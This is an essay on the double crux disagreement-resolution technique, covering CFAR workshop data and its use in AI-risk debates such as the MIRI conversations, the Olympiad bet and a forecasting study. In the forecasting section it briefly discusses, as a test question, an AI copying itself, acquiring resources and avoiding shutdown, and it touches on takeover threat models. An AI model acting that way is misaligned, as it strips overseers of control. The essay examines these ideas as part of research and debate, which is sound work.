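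CFAR tried something close to an experiment on double crux at one workshop. Tyre and Lauren Lee taught half the participants the method in the usual way, while Sabien discussed with the other half how truth-seeking conversations go wrong and what a good one is like. According to Sabien, the double crux group did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve real disagreements.

That favors the technique, but only weakly. Sabien gave no figures and didn't explain how anyone judged the conversations, and the groups had different teachers. Sabien also pointed out that the comparison was confounded because nobody had told the second group to turn their disagreements into concrete observations or predictions. Since Tyre attributes about 60% of the method's power to being specific, this omission alone might account for the result. A fairer comparison would teach both groups to make their disagreements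 concrete, but only one to look for B.

Lewis preferred a procedure that the best philosophers Lewis knew seemed to follow. Each person offers the considerations that most affect their credence in A. The two then rank these by how far discussion is likely to move either of them, start at the top, and move on from each item when it stops being worth the time. They stop and read if they find they don't know the literature.

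By this method, it can be better to ignore a double crux. Suppose a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, and a deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, disagree about euthanasia. Switching moral theories might move the utilitarian's credence by 0.6, but if a conversation has only a 1% chance of causing that switch, the expected movement is 0.006. Learning whether legal safeguards prevent abuse might move it by only 0.15, but if a conversation has a 20% chance of changing the utilitarian's mind on that question, the expected movement is 0.03, five times as much. Lewis observed that philosophers in this position tend not to debate the moral theories.

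Sabien thought that Lewis's procedure was about 85% the same as double crux. Lewis put the overlap at 25%, because the procedure doesn't require a shared claim or one that could change anyone's mind by itself. A claim that could easily move both people would rank near the top of Lewis's list anyway, so the methods differ mainly when no such claim exists. In those cases, Lewis's advice seems better. But the evidence for it, Lewis's impressions of a few exceptional people, is no stronger than CFAR's, and Lewis conceded that even most philosophers don't argue as well as they do. Sabien compared the objection to criticizing an afternoon martial arts class because black belts fight better. Sabien wanted any replacement to take at most an hour to explain and another hour to practice, and to help at least a third of the people who practiced it.

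### What CFAR's workshops measured

The only figures in the thread came from Dan. At CFAR workshops, participants paired off, found something they disagreed about, and tried to double crux for about 20 minutes, with a few staff members available to help. On a short form afterward, 61 of 124 people (49%) answered "Yes" when asked whether they and their partner had found a double crux, and the rest chose "No", "Sort of" or "Almost". Those who answered "Yes" rated the value of the conversation at 8.08 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.56 for the others.

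Finding a good disagreement seems to have mattered more. Dan gave an average of 8.14 for the 86 people who had easily found an interesting one (a rating of 7 or higher), against 7.08 for everyone else. Dan also reported the first row of this table, and the other rows can be calculated from the totals.

| Easily found a disagreement | Found a double crux | People | Average value of the conversation |
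|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 43 | 8.35 |
| Yes | No | 43 | 7.9 |
| No | Yes | 18 | 7.4 |
| No | No | 20 | 6.8 |

People who found a double crux rated their satisfaction with the conversation about half a point higher than people who didn't. The difference was about a full point between people who easily found a disagreement to discuss and people who struggled to find one. People who easily found a disagreement but no double crux were happier with the conversation than people who struggled to find a disagreement but did find a double crux.

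These figures show that most participants liked the exercise and that about half believed it had succeeded, but not that anyone changed their mind. The form also had no question about whether B was a crux for each person, which Tyre's facilitators do check. A double crux belongs to both partners, so they should give the same answer. But 61 people answered "Yes", which is an odd number, so at least one of them had a partner who either gave a different answer or isn't in the data. No comparison group spent the 20 minutes talking in some other way.

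Sabien put more weight on CFAR's wider experience. CFAR had taught double crux to several hundred people at workshops, and to well over a thousand counting crash courses, and had kept it while dropping other classes. Lewis replied that practitioners of alternative medicine can point to a larger number of satisfied customers. The people who judged the technique had designed it, taught it or paid to learn it, at a time when CFAR charged $3,900 for a workshop. They had also just spent several days with people they liked. Lewis thought CFAR's staff should heavily discount even their own experience for the same reasons. That seems right if the question is whether double crux works better than ordinary careful conversation, since nobody can judge that without a comparison. But a few well-described cases are enough to show that double cruxes exist, so the discount is too harsh on that question.

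In the thread, Sabien also said how often people would need to be able to find double cruxes for the technique to be worthwhile. Sabien would value it highly if they could do so in 40–70% of disagreements, and significantly but not highly at 25–40%. At 10–25%, Sabien would lean toward giving up work on it, and would find anything below 10% confusing. The workshop figure of 49% falls in the 40–70% range.

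Sabien later gave a much lower estimate in the comments on the handbook chapter, guessing that a belief has one dominant crux about a third of the time. If this holds independently for each person, both will have one in about a ninth of disagreements, and the two cruxes still have to be the same claim. A commenter suggested that double cruxes would then be available about 5% of the time at most, and Sabien agreed that this "sounds about right" for genuine ones. That is too rare to justify the technique by the 2017 thresholds.

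The two figures can both be accurate if many participants who answered "Yes" had found something less than a double crux, perhaps a crux for one of them or just an important consideration. Another commenter on the chapter suggested that students eager to please an impressive teacher might talk themselves into a false crux. Sabien found this plausible but had tried to allow for it, partly by drawing on cases that came to light well after the class. Sabien added that CFAR had increasingly favored "the spirit of double crux", in which people look for concrete claims and are open about what their beliefs rest on, over following the procedure literally. This concedes much to Lewis, who had complained that the benefit came entirely from the spirit.

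### Few public examples

A few complete transcripts would help settle what people are finding, but supporters have published very little. The example they cited most in 2017 was a conversation between Sarah Constantin and John Salvatier, held in front of an audience, about whether the rationalist community was achieving anything intellectually. Constantin wrote a summary of it. Two people who had watched described it in the comments on *Musings on Double Crux*, and one of them had learned more about the technique from watching than from anything they had read, including Sabien's essay. Lewis, who had only the summary, struggled to find a double crux in it. Much of the discussion was about the progress of Salvatier's own project, and it was unclear that good progress would have changed Constantin's mind about the community.

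The day after Lewis's post, Raemon published another example, a written exchange with the LessWrong user gjm. They discussed whether *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, popular fan fiction about reasoning, belonged on the site's front page. Dan recommended their lists as real attempts at stating cruxes. Lewis admired how they argued, but thought their "cruxes" were just considerations they found important.

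There are reasons other than failure for the shortage. The second person who watched Constantin and Salvatier noticed that they addressed each other's concerns but never reached the points that mattered to the audience. Such conversations can also get very personal, and other commenters feared that hostile readers would use a public change of mind against them. Sabien complained that no skeptic had offered to try double crux with CFAR's staff in public. Lewis declined to, arguing that one more personal report, even Lewis's own, shouldn't count for much. Tyre had seen double crux resolve disagreements completely, but mostly between members of CFAR's staff, who knew the technique far better than most people ever will.

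Tyre was also unconvinced in 2017 that double crux was the best framework for resolving disagreements, and more often used a one-sided method that asks nothing special of the other person. Still, in January 2019 Tyre led an experimental weekend for alumni at which a dozen invited mentors tested a double crux curriculum, according to CFAR's *May newsletter*. CFAR's 2025 description of its new workshops lists Double Crux among the classic classes it was keeping because they were "particularly good or notable". CFAR did not bring back Internal Double Crux, a separate technique for conflicts within one person's mind, which it had stopped teaching at its main workshops shortly before 2020. Neither that description nor the announcement of the workshops mentions a controlled trial of double crux. In the announcement, CFAR says it has yet to work out what data to collect about its effect on people,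 and asks readers for suggestions.

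## Looking for cruxes in disagreements about AI risk

People have looked for cruxes in disagreements about AI risk several times, and some of these attempts left long written records. None of the attempts below used the double crux technique as CFAR teaches it. In conversations, people borrowed the word "crux" and sometimes asked each other the questions that Tyre's facilitators ask. In the largest study, researchers redefined the word so that they could measure cruxes. We can't learn from these cases whether the technique works, but we can see what sort of cruxes people find on this subject.

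### The MIRI conversations

In late 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety nonprofit whose work Lewis and Shulman had bet on, published transcripts of a series of online conversations. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, began the first one on September 5. They typed to each other on Discord while Nate Soares of MIRI moderated. Ngo and Soares kept running summaries in Google Docs, where other people could reply. Ajeya Cotra, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and several others joined later conversations.

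Ngo and Yudkowsky's A, the claim they disagreed about, was that alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is extremely difficult. Yudkowsky hoped they could settle this that day. Ngo agreed that it would be very hard for humans to align arbitrarily capable AI, but he was more optimistic because he expected AI to be doing most of the alignment work by the time such systems existed.

Yudkowsky replied that once a few groups had AI that could destroy the world, he expected them to have between three months and two years before too many others had it as well. One of the groups would need to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to prevent the disaster. Ngo suggested that the act could be to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought an AI capable of this would already need to be so well aligned that using it for something else first would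 make more sense. Ngo wrote, "Okay, this seems like a crux on my end."

B was now roughly the claim that any AI able to solve alignment would be too dangerous to use for it. Yudkowsky didn't say whether this was a crux for him too, but he gave reasons for believing it, mainly that such an AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

Ngo then tried a more basic claim, which he found plausible: people could build AI that understands the world much better than humans do but is much less "agentic", meaning less inclined to pursue goals by acting in the world. He asked, "Is this a crux for you?", the question in Tyre's fourth move. Yudkowsky didn't answer yes or no. He wrote that he would have learned "very new and very exciting facts about intelligence" if certain problems turned out not to be about searching for whatever gets the best result. He thought the abilities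 that solve hard intellectual problems are largely the same ones that make an AI dangerous. He compared this to driving, where nobody could build a system that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones.

Yudkowsky and Ngo agreed on several smaller points. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might prove a single theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorizing huge numbers of shallow patterns, though he didn't think this resembled solving alignment. He also thought that an AI with the intelligence of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like math, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Ngo argued that evolution did very little to make human brains good at science, so an Einstein-level scientist should be much easier to build than an AI equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but thought Ngo would overestimate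 the difference until Ngo understood what the two abilities have in common. When Ngo proposed discussing that, Yudkowsky said he hadn't had much luck explaining it to anyone.

In a little over an hour, they had gone from the difficulty of alignment to how much scientific ability has in common with the ability to seize power. Sabien would count this as progress, and the new question may have been close to a double crux. But neither man changed his view on A during the exchange, or confirmed that a different answer to the new question would change it. Yudkowsky had warned that ruling out five reasons for failure doesn't help much if two harder ones remain, which is close to Lewis's objection that a belief can rest on many considerations. Their only way to check the claim was for Yudkowsky to explain it.

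Yudkowsky later wrote that he had looked evasive because he came with guesses about where Ngo might be stuck, while Ngo came with questions. He thought it would have looked better if both had stated their positions first. He also asked readers not to summarize any of his replies as his main argument, because everyone he talks to has different sticking points. If he's right, a double crux that one pair finds may be of little use to another pair.

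Jaan Tallinn, who commented on the exchange, thought the main crux was instead whether an AI that gets close enough to general intelligence is bound to keep improving until it causes a catastrophe. Yudkowsky split this into two claims. He was very confident that an AI well above the best human minds could go on to become superintelligent. He was much less sure whether AI would already be improving quickly before it reached that level.

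A LessWrong commenter later judged that this kind of effort had led many readers to update but had "not really changed the mind of the people doing the arguing". This is one person's impression, and readers didn't all update in the same direction. One wrote that engaging more closely with the conversations would have kept them from the serious mistake of investing years in an alignment community whose plans assumed Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong. Another thought language models had since proved Yudkowsky quite wrong by showing that an AI can be fairly intelligent without being agentic.

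The first commenter thought agreement might take 10 to 100 times as much work as people had put in so far. Someone replied that two experts from rival schools would rarely agree after a week of talking, and suggested that a pair make it their only job for six months.

Yudkowsky later talked for four hours with the computer scientist Mark Miller about the least risky way to deal with superintelligent AI, with Christine Peterson moderating. The organizers billed it as a discussion of their cruxes, not as a double crux. Yudkowsky warned of catastrophe if nobody controls such AI, while Miller wanted to decentralize power and preserve human institutions. They also discussed secure software and whether the future will have one dominant power or many. A natural B, or shared crux, for them would be the claim that many separate AI systems could keep one another in check. Miller's plan seems to depend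 on this claim, and Yudkowsky might see less need for central control if it were true.

### The Olympiad prediction

One disagreement from the MIRI conversations became a prediction with a date. In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected AI to progress more smoothly, compared their odds that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put his probability at 8% and Yudkowsky's at 16% or more, which he treated as exactly 16% when Yudkowsky didn't raise it. They staked credibility rather than money on whether, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would be capable of winning gold within its time limits.

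In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both announced gold-medal results at the International Math Olympiad. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said that the company's model had worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access, and had written its proofs in ordinary language (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), both companies' models solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. The Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve to "yes" if either man acknowledged success. A commenter on Christiano's post reported that the market had resolved to "yes", "with Paul confirming".

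If the result had a probability of 16% on Yudkowsky's view and 8% on Christiano's, it should double a bystander's odds in favor of Yudkowsky's view. Someone who had trusted them equally should now favor Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, or about 67%, and someone who had favored Christiano by 4 to 1 should still favor him by 2 to 1. Without a gold medal, the odds would have shifted toward Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1.

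Even a factor of two is probably too much, because the 16% and the 8% were quick guesses about a field that neither man had studied closely, rather than predictions that followed from their general views of AI. A commenter told Christiano that a factor of about 1.05 would be more reasonable. Christiano agreed that he shouldn't have told people to double the weight they gave Yudkowsky, and moved the advice to a footnote.

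Christiano had also said in advance how he would update. A gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI capabilities, from 30% to 50%. Because he gave gold only an 8% chance, a failure to win it could consistently lower the 25% only to about 24%, since 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × 0.237 ≈ 0.25. So the prediction was a crux of sorts for his views on timing and takeoff, but only a gold medal, which he thought unlikely, would have changed them much. He didn't say how the result would affect his view of AI risk. Yudkowsky had also thought gold was unlikely, so a failure couldn't have changed his views much either.

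Christiano did not think the result would tell them much about their deeper disagreements, such as whether progress is continuous in fields with heavy investment. They had looked for a prediction that would, but hadn't found one. Yudkowsky had suggested several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling in some four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until just before the end of the world.

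Epoch AI also thought the result showed little about how fast AI was improving. The five solved problems were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the unsolved sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved at the time. The 2025 contest therefore doesn't count against Christiano's more confident prediction, that an AI had a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem.

### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

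The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict events, made a much larger attempt. In 2022 it had run a tournament in which AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, was 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other, even though both had incentives to share persuasive arguments. They often agreed about the near future. One exception was when an AI would first win an Olympiad gold medal, which superforecasters expected in 2035 and experts in 2030. Both dates were too late, though the experts' was closer.

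*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports an adversarial collaboration between people who were skeptical of AI risk and people who were concerned about it. The two groups worked together from April 1 to May 31, 2023, to find out why they disagreed and what evidence would change their minds. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. The disputed claim, A, was that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

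Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator. This was much like a double crux conversation, but Rosenberg and colleagues defined a crux as a short-term question, usually to be settled by 2030, whose answer would be expected to change people's credence in A the most. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour each on the four most promising.

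| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
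| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The small convergence may have had little to do with the conversations. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited the government and public response to AI risk. That response had increased after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Only one cited something that sounds like an argument from the project, a better understanding of how often other species went extinct after humans appeared. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

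Scholars who take part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects report more updating. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), about 34% described some updating, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated". But these figures rely on participants' own accounts of whether they or their opponents had changed their views. Some participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study might also have said they had learned something, even though their forecasts barely changed.

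Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a survey at the end, each group could list most of the other's best arguments. But a commenter on the institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' list of the concerned group's arguments left out one that the concerned group had included in its own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The skeptics made the reverse argument, that many things must go wrong for humanity to go extinct. The omission was important because each group was treating the outcome it expected as the default.

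### How the study measured cruxes

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question in two ways. Its "value of information" is how much the answer would be expected to change one person's belief. Dai and colleagues, who later used the same idea to score AI models' questions, express it in terms of uncertainty. If someone's credence in A is p, their uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

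This is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The value of information is the person's present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty they expect to have after learning whether B is true:

H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)],

where q is their credence in B, and p₁ and p₀ are their credences in A if B is true and if B is false.

Learning whether A is true would remove 100% of a person's uncertainty about A. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scale with a concerned participant who puts A at 25% and B at 20%, and who would put A at 6.2% if B were true and 29.7% if it were false. The formula gives an expected reduction of about 0.04 bits, or 5% of this person's uncertainty about A. A skeptic who puts A at 1% and B at 20%, and who would put A at 3.37% if B were true and 0.41% if it were false, would expect a reduction of about 9%. At least half of the participants in each group had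 a question in roughly this range.

The second score, "value of discrimination", measures how much an answer is expected to narrow or widen the gap between two people. It is closer to double crux than the first score, because a question can be very informative to both people and still leave them as far apart as before. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48 (about 5%). By contrast, settling B closed the whole gap between Ana and Ben when they both accepted the same two if-then statements.

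The METR question has some features of a double crux. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously, and the concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without one. Other questions mattered mostly to one side. The concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment research, while the skeptics' best were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Common topics, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, were weak cruxes for both groups.

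Vague wording was a problem here too. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong couldn't tell what "avoid shutdown" required. An AI might only need to rent servers from several companies, so that one copy could replace another, or it might need to break into secure computing clusters, which is much harder. Two people could agree on the crux and then disagree about whether it had happened.

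Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. It makes sense to update on this, since trusted people who change their minds have probably learned something. But the question doesn't help a pair find the source of their disagreement, because it doesn't identify what their peers would have learned.

### Why the near future explains so little

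The two groups may still have had a double crux despite the 5% figure. Under Sabien's definition, B is a crux if it would change your mind, however likely you think B is. The study's measure also depended on that likelihood, so an event that would transform both groups' views scores poorly if they consider it very unlikely. The study also tested questions one at a time. Nobody forecast what they would think if several surprising things happened together, so the study could have missed any conjunctive cruxes.

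Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question whose answer would bring them much closer, because otherwise they would already disagree less. But nobody can settle questions about the future early, so people can disagree widely and still have such a question, as Ana and Ben do. A better explanation is that a double crux has to be something people disagree about, and these groups expected fairly similar things from the next few years.

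They disagreed much more about what comes later. Rosenberg and colleagues list four main differences: how long AI will take to far surpass humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult even for advanced AI, and how well society will respond. Any of these might be a double crux for a particular pair, but none is easy to check by 2030. When B can't be tested, Sabien advises looking for a C that B depends on, but in eight weeks the participants found only weak ones.

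Beneath the four differences, the groups seemed to have different assumptions about how to make predictions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, and they gave more weight to arguments with several steps. One commenter thought they might rely on such arguments because of the position they hold, since people who predict a break with history need a theory to explain it, while skeptics can point to the record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong whoever makes them, and that it is a bad sign for the argument about AI risk that it failed to persuade people with good forecasting records. The study can't settle whether this is a bad sign, because forecasters have mostly earned their records on questions that resolve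 within two years.

Some of the disagreement may also matter less than it appears from the forecasts. Several skeptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high. One thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance. If both people in a pair believe this, the probability of catastrophe is not a crux for what to do, and they might do better to choose a policy as their A.

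The institute has kept looking for better questions. In a related project, it interviewed AI experts to find early signs of extinction risk and had eight superforecasters assess the results. The questions due to resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Three of the researchers behind Dai and colleagues' benchmark also work at the institute. The benchmark covers only events that markets price and that resolve soon. Most of the questions from the 2023 study will have answers in 2030, but Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far to trust a group about 2100 if it turns out to be right about 2030.
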